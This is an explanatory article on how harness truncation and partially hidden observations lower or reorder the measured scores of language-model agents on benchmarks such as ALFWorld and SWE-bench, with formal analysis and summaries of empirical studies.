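# How truncated and partial observations distort the measured performance of language-model agents

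## What does an agent in a simulated environment see, and where is information cut?

A language-model agent is a language model joined to software that carries out the actions the model writes and sends back the results. Researchers test these agents in simulated environments, such as households described in text, copies of websites, code repositories and databases, and usually score them by the share of tasks they complete. The agent gets all its information about the environment from the software, which often sends only part of a long list, file or log because the whole thing costs money to process and may not fit into the model's input. An agent can therefore fail a task because it lacked a fact, and this lowers its score just as much as a failure of reasoning would.

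Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) print a sample game from *ALFWorld*, a widely used set of household games played in text. The agent must find two remote controls and put them in an armchair. The opening text lists 31 places in the room, most of them drawers. The armchair is fourth on the list, the sofa, where one remote control lies, is thirteenth, and "sidetable 2", where the other lies, is nineteenth. In the printed walkthrough, the agent delivers both in ten actions. The real game prints the whole list. If the software showed only the first fifteen entries and ended the sentence there with a full stop, the agent could still find the remote control on the sofa, but it could then open all eleven drawers on the shortened list without ever learning that sidetable 2 exists.

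A clever agent might guess that there is probably a sidetable 2, because the shortened list still contains sidetable 3 and sidetable 5. But the ALFWorld prompt in *AgentBoard* (2024), an evaluation suite for agents, instructs the model to mention only objects and receptacles that are present in the observation. An agent that obeys this instruction cannot act on its guess, so it cannot finish the task.

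### The loop between model and environment

An agent works in a loop. The model writes an action, such as "go to dresser 1". The harness, the software between the model and the environment, extracts the action from the model's text and runs it. The environment then moves to a new state, which is everything true of it at that moment, whether or not the agent sees it. The harness turns the result into an observation (the text or image the agent receives), adds it to the history of the run and sends the history to the model, which writes the next action. The loop ends when the agent finishes, gives up or runs out of steps.

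The same state can produce different observations. WebArena, a benchmark built from working copies of websites, can present a page as a screenshot, as HTML or as an accessibility tree, which is a structured text description of the page's elements. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) counts truncation policies as part of the harness, along with tools, prompts and control flow. The harness, rather than the model or the environment, therefore often determines how much of a result the model reads. Two teams can test the same model on the same tasks but show it different amounts of each result.

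### What ALFWorld reveals, and when

ALFWorld turns tasks from ALFRED, a dataset of household chores in a 3D simulator, into text games. Its 120 rooms are divided equally among kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. Each room contains movable objects, such as mugs and apples, and receptacles, the benchmark's term for anything that can hold an object, such as a fridge, drawer or sofa. All six types of task begin with finding something.

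The first observation lists every receptacle the agent can walk to and none of the movable objects. When the agent goes to an open surface, it sees what lies on it, but at a closed container it sees only that the container is closed until it opens it. Taking, placing, heating, cooling or cleaning an object returns a one-line confirmation. An action that fails or changes nothing returns "Nothing happens" whatever the reason, so the agent cannot tell a misspelt command from a receptacle that does not exist.

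This makes searching slow. If all 21 drawers and the cabinet in the remote-control game start out closed, each takes two actions to check, and the nine open places take one each. A complete search therefore takes 53 actions, not counting any needed to carry objects. Shridhar and colleagues stopped their training games at 50 steps. An agent does well here by guessing sensibly where people leave remote controls, which is part of what the benchmark is meant to test. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) uses ALFWorld's closed receptacles as a stress test because no single observation is enough to determine what they contain.

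ALFWorld also has a visual mode, in which an object detector identifies objects in rendered images and lists them as text. Any object the detector misses is absent from that text. In this mode, Shridhar and colleagues' agent, BUTLER, completed 10% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms. With perfect detection and a perfect movement controller, it completed 26%. The component that chose the actions was the same in both runs, but detection and movement control both changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of missed objects.

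### Partial observability in symbols

The standard mathematical description of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such environments, defines a POMDP in seven parts.

In ALFWorld they are roughly these:

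- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states. One state fixes where every object is, which doors are open, what is hot or clean, and where the agent stands.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, such as "open drawer 5".
- $\mathcal{P}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the transition function, the probability that action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ leads to state $s_{t+1}$. Opening a closed drawer leads to a state with an open drawer.
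- $\mathcal{R}(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward. In the simplest case it is 1 for completing the task and 0 for everything else.
- $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, and $\mathcal{O}(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)$, the observation function, gives the probability of receiving observation $o_t$ for a given state and action.
- $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less.

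The agent never receives $s_t$ itself, so it chooses each action based on the history $h_t$, the sequence of observations, actions and rewards so far. A policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ gives the probability of each action for each history. For a language-model agent, the history is the text in the prompt and the model is the policy.

An agent that cannot see the state can still keep a belief, which is the probability of each state given the history so far, $b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid h_t)$. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, wrote one by hand for ALFWorld. An object starts with an equal probability of being in each receptacle that could hold it. When the agent searches a receptacle and does not find the object, the probability there drops to zero and the others scale up to sum to one. Language models completed more tasks when they could query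 this belief during the game, which suggests that they do not track these probabilities very well on their own.

If the agent applies the rule to all 31 receptacles when looking for the remote control on sidetable 2, each starts with probability 1/31. After ten unsuccessful searches, each of the remaining 21 has probability 1/21. If the list is cut to 15 entries without notice, each of those starts at 1/15 and sidetable 2 starts at zero. Once the agent has searched all 15, no probability remains, so the rule divides by zero. A person would probably conclude that the list was incomplete. If the list had ended with a note that 16 entries were missing, the agent could have reserved 16/31 of the probability for places it had not yet seen, and the obvious next step would have been to ask for the rest.

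In the formal model the cut touches only the observation function. Write $c$ for the rule by which the harness shortens text. The agent receives $c(o_t)$ where it would have received $o_t$, so its effective observation function is

$$\tilde{\mathcal{O}}(\tilde{o} \mid s, a) = \sum_{o \,:\, c(o) = \tilde{o}} \mathcal{O}(o \mid s, a)$$

The sum is over all full observations that become identical when shortened. Two rooms that differ only beyond the cut produce the same text, even if they require different actions. Shortening doesn't change the states, transitions or rewards. An evaluator who lowers a cap therefore changes the test without changing the tasks or the scoring code, and on some tasks this lowers the best score any agent could reach.

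### Hidden, cut or dropped

A closed drawer hides its contents by design. The agent can open it, and part of the skill under test is realizing that it should. Some researchers build whole experiments around hidden information. For example, in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) withheld the layout and contents of five-room houses and let agents discover them by acting.

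A cut by the harness is different because it comes after the agent has taken the right action, such as opening a drawer or running a search. The environment returns the answer, but the harness removes part of it before passing it to the model. Whether the agent can recover the missing part depends on what actions it has, and often on whether it can tell that anything is missing.

Information can also disappear after the model has read it. Long runs outgrow the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, and many harnesses drop or condense older observations before that point. BUTLER kept a queue of its five most recent distinct observations. Shridhar and colleagues also kept the opening list of receptacles in the input at every step, because the agent needed those names to write valid actions.

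The model's own answer can also hit a length limit. Inspect, the open-source evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), controls this limit with a setting separate from its cap on tool output. The answer limit does not affect what the agent sees.

Hiding information and cutting it are not always easy to tell apart. The example code in WebArena's README, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, limits the observation to the current viewport, a window of 1280 by 720 pixels, so everything further down the page is missing. A human visitor would also see only that much and would scroll. Whether this is a realistic feature of the task or a cut by screen area probably depends on whether the agent has a working scroll action. Time limits can blur the distinction too. According to UK AISI's *inspect ai.tool*, a reference page for Inspect's tools, the framework's command-line session waits up to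 30 seconds for output by default and returns an empty string if none arrives, and the model may need several calls to collect everything a slow command prints.

### Forms of truncation

Truncation means cutting an observation at a fixed length or number of items. A second sample game from Shridhar and colleagues shows why the position of the cut matters. The agent must examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp, and the desk holds ten objects, in this order: pen 1, bowl 1, alarmclock 2, pencil 2, pencil 3, creditcard 3, book 1, alarmclock 3, keychain 3, book 2. A harness that kept only the first four would show the agent alarmclock 2 but not alarmclock 3.

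- If it keeps the start, the agent reads pen 1, bowl 1, alarmclock 2 and pencil 2, and has its clock.
- If it keeps the end, the agent reads book 1, alarmclock 3, keychain 3 and book 2, and has a different clock.
- If it keeps both ends and removes the middle, the agent reads pen 1, bowl 1, keychain 3 and book 2, and has no clock at all. (A third clock stands beside the lamp on another table, so a persistent agent could still win.)
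- If it caps the number of characters and not the number of items, the text may break off inside a word, at "alarmcl".
- If it divides the list into pages, the agent reads the first four objects and can ask for the next four.
- If it substitutes a summary, the agent reads something like "stationery, books and two alarm clocks", which is true but lacks the exact name it needs in order to pick one up.

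All of these exist in working software. An early documentation page for the CodeAct agent of OpenDevin, a coding project now called OpenHands, describes a function that removes the middle of long observations (*agenthub.codeact_agent.codeact_agent*). A programming course by the cloud company Vercel caps a text-search tool at the first 50 matches. Older documentation for SWE-agent, a coding harness from Princeton NLP, describes a second model that summarises any output above a set number of lines. Pydantic's *tool output limits*, part of the documentation for a Python agent framework, describes a paging scheme that stores the complete output and gives the model one tool to read slices of it and another to search it.

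Each form can be silent or marked. Silent truncation leaves no sign, so the list of four objects looks like everything on the desk. Marked truncation adds a notice, sometimes with advice on how to get the rest. Vercel's search tool prints the total number of matches and the number shown. Pydantic's markers name the stored copy and the tool that reads it. If the framework kept no copy, they instead include advice to run the original tool again. Rerunning it helps only if the agent narrows its request, because an identical call would normally hit the same cap.

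### How large the caps are

Default caps differ by a factor of twenty among the harnesses below. The figures for SWE-agent and deepagents, a harness that works with models from several vendors, come from Kumar and Pandey (2026), *TurnCost*, and from Arjmandi. The figure for Inspect comes from UK AISI's list of settings, *Options*. The token counts are conversions that assume plain English text and about four characters per token, a rule of thumb that Pydantic also uses.

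| Harness | Default cap on one tool result | Approximate tokens | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 100,000 characters | 25,000 | Kumar and Pandey, October 2026 |
| deepagents | 100,000 bytes | 25,000 | Arjmandi, September 2026 |
| Inspect | 16,384 bytes | 4,100 | UK AISI, undated |
| CodeAct agent (OpenDevin) | 5,000 characters | 1,250 | *agenthub.codeact_agent.codeact_agent*, undated, historical |

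SWE-agent would show the agent all of a 50,000-character build log, while Inspect's default limit would let through about a third of it. Inspect's limit is in bytes. Each character of plain English text takes one byte, but most Chinese characters take three in UTF-8, so the default holds about 5,500 of them.

Most observations are far shorter than these limits, at least in coding. Kumar and Pandey examined 600 published runs of coding agents, half under SWE-agent and half under OpenHands. The median observation had between 118 and 286 tokens, depending on the model and harness. They attribute this to the design of the tools rather than to the caps, because viewing one region of a file or running one test returns only a few hundred tokens. (This is also a partial view, though one that the agent chooses.) Truncation markers appeared in 518 of 56,164 observations (0.92%), but these were spread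 across 367 of the 600 runs, so about three in five runs contained at least one marked cut. The marker included advice on how to recover the content in 468 cases and no advice in the other 50.

The true frequency could well be higher. A search for markers cannot find silent truncation, and the collection excludes runs that reached the iteration limit, where one would expect to find an agent that kept rereading a huge log until it ran out of steps.

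Knowing a harness's default cap is also not enough to tell whether it removed anything in a particular evaluation. Arjmandi reran twelve repository tasks with the deepagents cap lowered from 100,000 to 30,000 bytes, closer to what vendors' own harnesses use, but could not determine afterwards whether the lower cap had cut any observations.

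## How far can a cut observation lower or reorder scores?

Cutting observations can lower every agent's score to near zero, and it can make a weaker agent outscore a stronger one. It cannot raise the highest success rate that any agent could reach with the observations and actions available to it.

### Why a cut cannot raise the ceiling

In the remote-control game, an agent that reads all 31 places can use any strategy written for an agent that reads only the first 15, and do exactly as well, by ignoring the last 16. It can also do better, because it knows about sidetable 2.

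The same reasoning works in any environment. The cut text $c(o)$ is a function of the full text $o$, so anyone who has $o$ can work out $c(o)$. Take any policy $\tilde{\pi}$ for the cut version and define a policy for the full version by

$$\pi(a_t \mid h_t) = \tilde{\pi}(a_t \mid c(h_t))$$

where $c(h_t)$ is the history with every observation shortened. The two policies choose their first action with the same probabilities, so the next state has the same probabilities too, and the same holds at every later step. They therefore have the same expected success. This is true of every $\tilde{\pi}$, including the best one, so the best policy for the full version does at least as well as the best policy for the cut version. The argument assumes that both versions offer the same actions and the same number of steps.

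Blackwell (1951) proved a more general version in *Comparison of Experiments*, which compares experiments by the decisions they support. An experiment here is anything that produces an outcome whose probabilities depend on the unknown state of the world, so an observation counts as one. One experiment is more informative than another if a decision-maker can achieve with the first any expected loss achievable with the second, whatever the loss function. Blackwell showed that this holds whenever the second outcome can be generated from the first by a rule that doesn't depend on the state. Such a rule, which may be random, is now called a garbling, and truncation is a simple one. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) notes that observing two variables is more informative than observing one of them alone. The two variables could be the first 25 entries of a list and the remaining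 15.

Conversely, if one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision problem, the second must be a garbling of the first. Blackwell's 1951 proof covered only two possible states. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof of the equivalence that also covers experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

A harness that caps observations at 100,000 characters is at least as good as one that caps them at 30,000 if both keep the start of the text, because one can produce the shorter version from the longer. But two harnesses can't be ranked this way if one keeps the first four objects on the desk and the other keeps the last four. Which is better depends on whether the agent needs pen 1, which only the first harness keeps, or keychain 3, which only the second keeps.

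*New Sufficient Conditions for Lower Bounding the Optimal Policy of a POMDP* (2018) states the corresponding result for tasks with many steps. In controlled sensing, where the agent chooses which sensor to read, observations that are noisier in Blackwell's sense cannot increase the optimal reward. The imitation argument above extends this result to environments that the agent's actions change.

The result applies only to cuts made after the observation exists. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives a small decision problem in which merging some states before they pass through a noisy channel raises the best expected payoff from 3/8 to 1/2. In ALFWorld's visual mode, simplifying the image before the object detector runs could therefore conceivably help even a perfect agent, but shortening the detector's list afterwards could not.

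### Real models can do better with less text

The argument assumes that the agent can ignore useless text, which language models can't fully do. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports tests that added irrelevant text to standalone benchmark questions. Models did worse on some questions and better on others, and the affected questions mostly differed from model to model. Letting the models reason for longer reduced the effect but did not remove it. A real agent can therefore score higher with shorter observations, as some experiments have found, even though shortening them does not raise the best possible score.

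Full text also takes up room that later steps need. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues. In one setting, the harness kept the whole history and ended the run when the history outgrew the context window. With a window of 128,000 tokens, the 550-billion-parameter version of Nemotron-3 solved 59.8% of the issues and the 30-billion-parameter version solved 24.8%. With a window of 32,000 tokens, the large model solved 6.4% and the small one 9.4%. Across the four models in the study, 78.7% of runs at the smaller size ended because the window was full. The reversal therefore comes from runs ending too early, not from a cut list or from the larger model becoming worse at fixing bugs.

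The ceiling still helps readers interpret a score. If missing information caps scores at 62.5%, an agent that scores 60% has done nearly as well as possible.

### A formula for the score

To get from the ceiling to an expected score, consider a task that depends on one item in a list, such as the location of a mug. Four probabilities matter:

- $v$ is the chance that the harness shows the item.
- $s$ is the chance that the agent succeeds once it knows the item.
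- $r$ is the chance that the agent recovers the item when the harness has hidden it, for example by asking for the next page.
- $g$ is the chance that the agent succeeds by guessing when it never learns the item.

With probability $v$ the agent reads the item and then succeeds with probability $s$. With probability $1-v$ the item is hidden. In that case the agent either recovers it and succeeds with probability $s$, or doesn't recover it and succeeds with probability $g$. Adding these up gives

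$$P(\text{success}) = v\,s + (1-v)\,[\,r\,s + (1-r)\,g\,]$$

Suppose a room has 40 objects, the harness shows only the first 25, and the agent cannot retrieve the rest. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the list and guessing never works, then $v = 25/40 = 0.625$ and $g = 0$. Even an agent with $s = 1$ then succeeds on only 62.5% of tasks.

Suppose two agents now have a working "next page" action. Agent A succeeds on 90% of tasks when it knows where the target is, but finds a hidden target only 10% of the time. Agent B succeeds on 75% of such tasks and finds a hidden target 90% of the time.

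- A scores $0.625 \times 0.90 + 0.375 \times 0.10 \times 0.90 \approx 59.6\%$.
- B scores $0.625 \times 0.75 + 0.375 \times 0.90 \times 0.75 \approx 72.2\%$.

A leads by 15 points with the full list but trails by almost 13 with the cut list. The table shows how the gap depends on the cap.

| Objects shown, out of 40 | Ceiling without recovery | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 90.0% | 75.0% |
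| 32 | 80% | 73.8% | 73.5% |
| 25 | 62.5% | 59.6% | 72.2% |
| 10 | 25% | 29.3% | 69.4% |

The order changes between 32 objects and 31, so a small change to a default setting could decide which agent wins.

Both rankings are valid. Someone who plans to use an agent with this same harness should prefer B, because asking for the next page is a useful skill. But B's higher score is not evidence that it is better at the household tasks themselves.

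Under the formula, a cut does not reorder agents if $g = 0$ and both have the same $r$, because it multiplies both scores by the same factor. With no recovery, A would still lead B, 56.3% to 46.9%, but the gap would shrink from 15 points to about 9, and random variation can hide a smaller gap more easily.

The formula assumes, for simplicity, that a recovered item is as useful as one the agent saw immediately, although recovery uses up steps and may leave too few to finish. It also assumes that hidden items belong to tasks that are no harder than the others. An evaluator could relax either assumption by letting $s$ vary from case to case.

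### Collapses and reversals in practice

The most extreme case is a mistake reported in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026), which tested three models on Ollama, a program for running models locally. Ollama's default settings left room for about 2,050 tokens of prompt, while the median prompt had about 5,500, and the server silently cut the rest. Each turn lost roughly two-thirds of its input, including the rules the agent had to follow and the descriptions of its tools. All three models scored 1% or less. One of them, Gemma-4, also produced malformed output 79% of the time, a problem that disappeared when the researchers set a large enough window. The cut affected the whole prompt and not just an observation, but the same arithmetic applies. When $v$, $r$ and $g$ are all near zero, $s$ hardly matters and the scores cannot rank the models.

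Evidence of reordering comes from Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*. They gave agents 116 questions about long conversations and a text-search tool. Sometimes the harness put the search results directly into the conversation, and sometimes it saved them to a file that the agent had to open or search. The file version deletes nothing, but it makes the score depend much more on $r$. In the researchers' own harness, the scores were:

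| Model | Results in the conversation | Results in a file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.4% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.7% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.2% | 85.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.6% | 83.6% |

The top two models became the bottom two. This suggests a real reordering, but the gaps in the new order are small. Haiku beat Opus by four questions in the file version. The scores also seem to vary a lot between runs. GPT-5.4 scored 89.7% in the paper's first experiment and 78.5% in the second, under what appears to be the same condition.

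Other comparisons have found stable rankings. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports a test of Claude-Opus-4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code on long AI research tasks under three harnesses. The models ranked in the same order under all three, and each model's best score from three attempts varied by at most 0.035 across harnesses. The formula predicts this if the harnesses hide little that matters or if the models are about equally good at recovering what is hidden, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

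### One score cannot separate skill from recovery

Suppose an evaluator knows that $v = 0.625$ and $g = 0$, and sees only that an agent scored 59.6%. The agent could be Agent A, with $s = 0.90$ and $r = 0.10$, or one with $s = 0.75$ and $r \approx 0.45$, or one that always recovers the hidden items but succeeds on only 59.6% of tasks. Any value of $s$ from 59.6% to 95.4% fits the score, because $s$ and $r$ are both unknown and there is only one equation.

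*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that scores on long tasks are not valid for comparing models unless researchers disclose the harness. Disclosing the harness, including the cap, helps an evaluator work out $v$ but does not separate $s$ from $r$. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) treats each rank as a claim that one agent is better than another and asks whether the published records are enough to identify that claim. Scores from the cut condition alone are not enough to identify a claim that A has a higher $s$ than B.

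A second run with the full list supplies the missing equation. There, $v = 1$ and the score is simply $s$. Writing $T$ for the score with the cut list and $F$ for the score with the full list, and keeping $g = 0$,

$$s = F, \qquad r = \frac{T/F - v}{1 - v}$$

For A this gives $s = 0.90$ and $r = (0.596/0.90 - 0.625)/0.375 \approx 0.10$, as it should. If guessing sometimes works, the evaluator also needs an estimate of $g$, perhaps from a third run in which the target is hidden and recovery is impossible.

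This has two weaknesses. First, the estimate of $r$ is noisy. With 200 independent tasks in each condition, the 95% interval for A's estimated recovery rate would extend roughly 22 percentage points either side. Counting recovery actions in the logs would be more precise. Second, if the longer list confuses the model, its score with the full list understates its $s$ with the short one.

Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, used a similar formula on real agents. The agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions by running PHREEQC, a geochemistry simulator. In one condition, the harness pasted the simulator's report into the conversation. In another, it saved the report to a file and gave the agent a table of contents. PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 of the agents' simulator calls and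 check three things on the numeric questions:

- how often the agent's simulations produced the correct value,
- how often the agent saw that value once a simulation had produced it,
- how often the agent gave the right answer once it had seen the value.

Accuracy is the product of these three rates, plus the share of answers the agent got right without seeing the value. This share is similar to the guessing term above.

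Moving the report to a file lowered GPT-5.2's first rate only from 65.0% to 62.5%, but it lowered the second from 96.6% to 90.7% and the third from 95.3% to 82.4%. The model ran about equally good simulations but used the results less well, often because it answered from a different output file with more digits and cut off the extra digits instead of rounding. GPT-5.4 made the same mistake, and its third rate fell from 99.0% to 89.0%. But its simulations produced the correct value more often, 80.0% of the time, up from 73.7%, and its overall accuracy showed no detectable change. Someone who looked only at its final scores would have concluded that moving the report made no difference.

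Zhang and colleagues also ran the two-condition test on 131 questions, stopping GPT-5.2's runs after the first successful simulation. They continued each run both with the report in the conversation and with the table of contents, so that only the delivery of the report differed. Over three repeats, accuracy was 71.2% with the report in the conversation and 61.8% with the table of contents, a difference of 9.4 points (95% interval 4.6 to 14.5).

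### "Not shown" is different from "not there"

So far the target has always existed. Now suppose the agent has to say whether there is a mug in the room, and half of all rooms have one. If there is a mug, it is equally likely to be at any of the 40 positions. The agent reads the first 25 entries and sees no mug. The probability that there is one anyway is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.375}{0.5 \times 0.375 + 0.5} \approx 27\%$$

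The numerator is the chance that the mug exists and is beyond the cut. The denominator is the same chance plus the chance that there is no mug. As in the remote-control game, an agent that doesn't know about the cut puts the probability at zero.

If the agent instead has to fetch a mug, the instruction suggests that there is one. An agent that is 99% sure there is a mug should still be 97% sure after not seeing it in the first 25 entries, so it has good reason to look further. A question like "is there any mug?" doesn't suggest that there is one, because "no" is a normal answer. The agent replies and stops, and the recovery rate $r$ is probably close to zero.

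With these numbers, an agent that answers "no" whenever it sees no mug is right 81% of the time. All its mistakes are in rooms that have a mug, and it is wrong about 37.5% of those. An agent that knows about the cut but cannot get the rest of the list would also do best by answering "no", since a mug is present in only 27% of the cases where it sees none. Knowing about the cut raises its score only if it can look further or if the scoring gives credit for "I can't tell".

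Counting is worse, because the agent needs to see every matching object. If there are two mugs among the 40 objects, both are in the first 25 only 38% of the time. For three mugs the figure is 23%, and for five it is 8%. If there are eight mugs, the agent sees five on average. It then reports a count that is too low but plausible, and it can't tell from the count that it missed any.

Tasks that ask for the cheapest product or the latest message have the same problem. A single hidden entry can be the correct answer, and the agent can still report the cheapest or latest of the entries it sees.

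### Why more runs do not remove the error

In the example, the target was equally likely to be anywhere in the list, but most software prints a list in the same order every time. If the mug is entry 31 in one run, it will be entry 31 in every run. So for any one task, $v$ is either 1 or 0, and 62.5% is the average over tasks.

Evaluators normally deal with unreliable scores by running the test again, which works for random errors. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports a resampling analysis of four models on 200 questions, in which 29.3% of single-run evaluations ranked the models differently from the average over many runs. Two of the models were only about two points apart, so small random differences could swap them. More runs make such ranking errors less common.

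More runs don't correct the error caused by a fixed cut. On 40 tasks, one for each position in the list, an agent with $s = 0.90$, no recovery and no lucky guesses has an expected score of 56.25%. A 95% interval is about 49% to 64% after one run of each task, and about 55.5% to 57% after a hundred runs of each. If the aim was to measure the 90%, the extra runs make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the right value.

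Shuffling the list before each run would not change the average score, but it would make the problem easier to notice. The agent would solve about 96% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, because each target would usually be visible in at least one of them. With a fixed order, it would solve 62.5% however many attempts it had. Tasks the agent fails on every attempt could also just be too hard, so an evaluator would still need to check whether the needed item was visible.

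When items appear in a fixed order, truncation can also hide the same kind every time. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, found this in their own agent, which diagnoses faults from records of Linux kernel activity. Their harness cut long tool results at a fixed number of characters, shortening 3,827 of 11,189 results over 720 runs. The results listed their fields in a fixed order, so when a result was cut, a field near the start still reached the model 99.3% of the time, but one near the end did so only 4.7% of the time. The early field contained evidence about faults that start a new process, while only the late field contained evidence about faults in containers that were already running. The agent diagnosed 40 to 55 of 60 faults of the first kind and 0 to 24 of 60 of the second. Sehgal and colleagues had previously attributed this gap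 to the limits of what kernel records can show.

They then tested whether the cut caused the gap, with less clear results. Reversing the order of the fields removed the evidence about new processes from the list. They expected the agent to fail, but it still named the right process in all 15 runs. That process was the busiest one in the recording, so it also appeared at the top of other tables. The agent needed a median of 76 tool calls, compared with 53 when nothing was cut. In the formula, $r$ stayed high because the agent had a second way to find the answer, though it took more steps. Under a strict step limit, those extra steps could have caused failures.

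The researchers also tried a recording from a real deployment, in which the faulty service was already running and did not stand out. The agent identified it in three of six runs with the repaired harness and in none of five with the original cut. This fits the idea that a cut does the most damage when the agent has no other way to get the missing information, but eleven runs on one recording are too few to tell how much of the original gap the cut caused.

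## What do tests that hide information on purpose measure?

Tests that hide information on purpose measure whether an agent can find out what it needs to know, and often how efficiently it does so. This is frequently the skill that matters. A coding agent that can find the file containing a bug is much more useful than one that can fix the bug only after someone names the file.

Hidden information is therefore not a flaw in itself. It is reasonable to count a failure against the agent if two conditions hold:

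- The agent can reach the hidden fact through its own actions within its step budget.
- The evaluator wants the task to measure that search.

ALFWorld's closed drawers meet both conditions, because opening a drawer takes one action and searching is part of the game. The remote-control game with its list cut to 15 places fails the first condition, because no action brings back the missing names. Adding a "show more" action would fix that, but the game would probably still fail the second condition, because household tests are rarely meant to measure whether agents ask for the rest of a list.

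In the first condition, "can reach" might mean that some sequence of actions gets to the fact in time, or that a systematic search always does. Under the weaker reading, a passable test can still depend heavily on lucky guesses.

### Hiding facts can change the cost and not the success rate

Huang and colleagues used the stronger reading to set the limit in their household tasks. They generated 100 problems from ALFWorld, each with five rooms, 15 receptacles and 15 movable objects. The agent must carry one object to a receptacle in a different room. The task description names every room, receptacle and object, but omits the four connections between rooms and the locations of all receptacles and objects. In each room, the agent sees the receptacles and the names of adjacent rooms, but it may have to open a container to see inside.

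The agent gets 20 attempts: 15 for the receptacles it might have to inspect, four for the hidden connections and one for the final plan. An attempt ends when the agent succeeds or when the simulator rejects an action, so exploratory moves that work don't use up attempts. An agent that reasons correctly should therefore never run out of attempts just because it lacked information. The agent also knows from the start that, for example, a hall cabinet exists, which an agent given a truncated list might not know.

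Huang and colleagues compared "aggressive" agents, which guess the missing facts and plan all the way to the goal, with "conservative" ones, which plan only from what they have observed. In some runs the model acted as a "planner" and wrote the actions itself. In others it acted as a "formalizer" and wrote a formal description of the problem in PDDL, a planning language, from which a conventional solver worked out the actions.

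The planners completed 98% to 100% of the household tasks. With DeepSeek-Flash, the aggressive planner needed 3.81 model calls per task and the conservative one 5.69, but the aggressive one had about twice as many failed attempts. The formalizers completed only 26% to 75%, and missing information doesn't explain all of their failures. Qwen3.8-27B's aggressive formalizer failed on 74 of the 100 problems but used only 3.33 attempts on average. If those 74 runs had used all 20 attempts, the average would have been at least 14.8. Most of them must have ended early, probably because of invalid PDDL, which caused nearly all of the same model's formalizer failures in a simpler game with nothing hidden.

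That simpler game, Coin Collector, also supplies the comparison between full and partial information, because the household tasks have no version with everything shown. The agent must reach a coin somewhere in nine rooms, and it always knows which room holds the coin. One version of each problem lists the connections between rooms and the other omits them all. The results for Gemini-3-Flash were:

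| Agent | Success, connections shown | Success, connections hidden | Attempts, shown → hidden | Model calls, shown → hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive planner | 100% | 99% | 1.00 → 3.68 | 1.00 → 3.68 |
| Conservative planner | 100% | 100% | 1.00 → 1.09 | 1.00 → 4.43 |
| Aggressive formalizer | 98% | 100% | 1.00 → 3.89 | 1.00 → 3.90 |
| Conservative formalizer | 95% | 100% | 1.00 → 1.29 | 1.67 → 4.91 |

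Hiding the map left success almost unchanged, but the planners needed about four times as many model calls. Someone who looked only at success rates would conclude that the missing information didn't matter. With a limit of three attempts, some of the runs that needed extra calls would have failed.

However, the agent had only one attempt when it could see the connections, and between nine and twelve when it couldn't. DeepSeek-Flash's conservative formalizer improved from 69% to 99% when the connections were missing. It often failed to update its own location, which ended the run when it had one attempt but let it try again when it had more.

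The game is also so easy to pass that passing it is weak evidence of skill at searching. Huang and colleagues wrote a simple program that picks each direction at random, weighted by how often the rooms connect that way across the dataset. It also solved every problem, taking an average of 63 moves, while the shortest route takes about four.

Knowledge can replace some of the search. When the researchers gave Gemini-3-Flash's aggressive planner ten true statistics about which rooms tend to be next to each other, the number of attempts it needed fell from 3.68 to 2.51.

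### How much of a detour is the agent's fault?

Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026), in *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, counted the steps that nine models took to reach a goal in partly hidden text mazes of 19 by 21 cells. The agent sees a 5×5 window around itself, and every cell it has seen stays on its map. It is given its own position and the goal's, and it chooses one move at a time without writing code or using tools. It has a generous limit of 400 steps, one more than the number of cells.

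There were three mazes. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal when the prompt contained five example moves.

| Maze | Shortest path | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 26 | 26 | 28 | 28 |
| Medium | 25 | 44 | 46 | never reached it |
| Hard | 24 | 32 | 40 | 50 |

GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B reached the goal in every attempt, with or without the examples. Random moves did so in 3% to 8% of attempts. Even with the examples, the other six models did badly in the two harder mazes, where seven of their twelve success rates were zero and the highest was 54%.

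These look like search failures. The weaker models tended to move up and right, got stuck in corners and sometimes repeated the same moves for more than 100 steps. In a separate task, where the aim was to reveal as much of the maze as possible, Llama-3.3-70B, given examples, uncovered 41% of the easy maze, while random moves uncovered 54%. Three mazes are a small sample, though, and the layout matters a lot, since GPT-5-mini always solved the hard maze but never the medium one.

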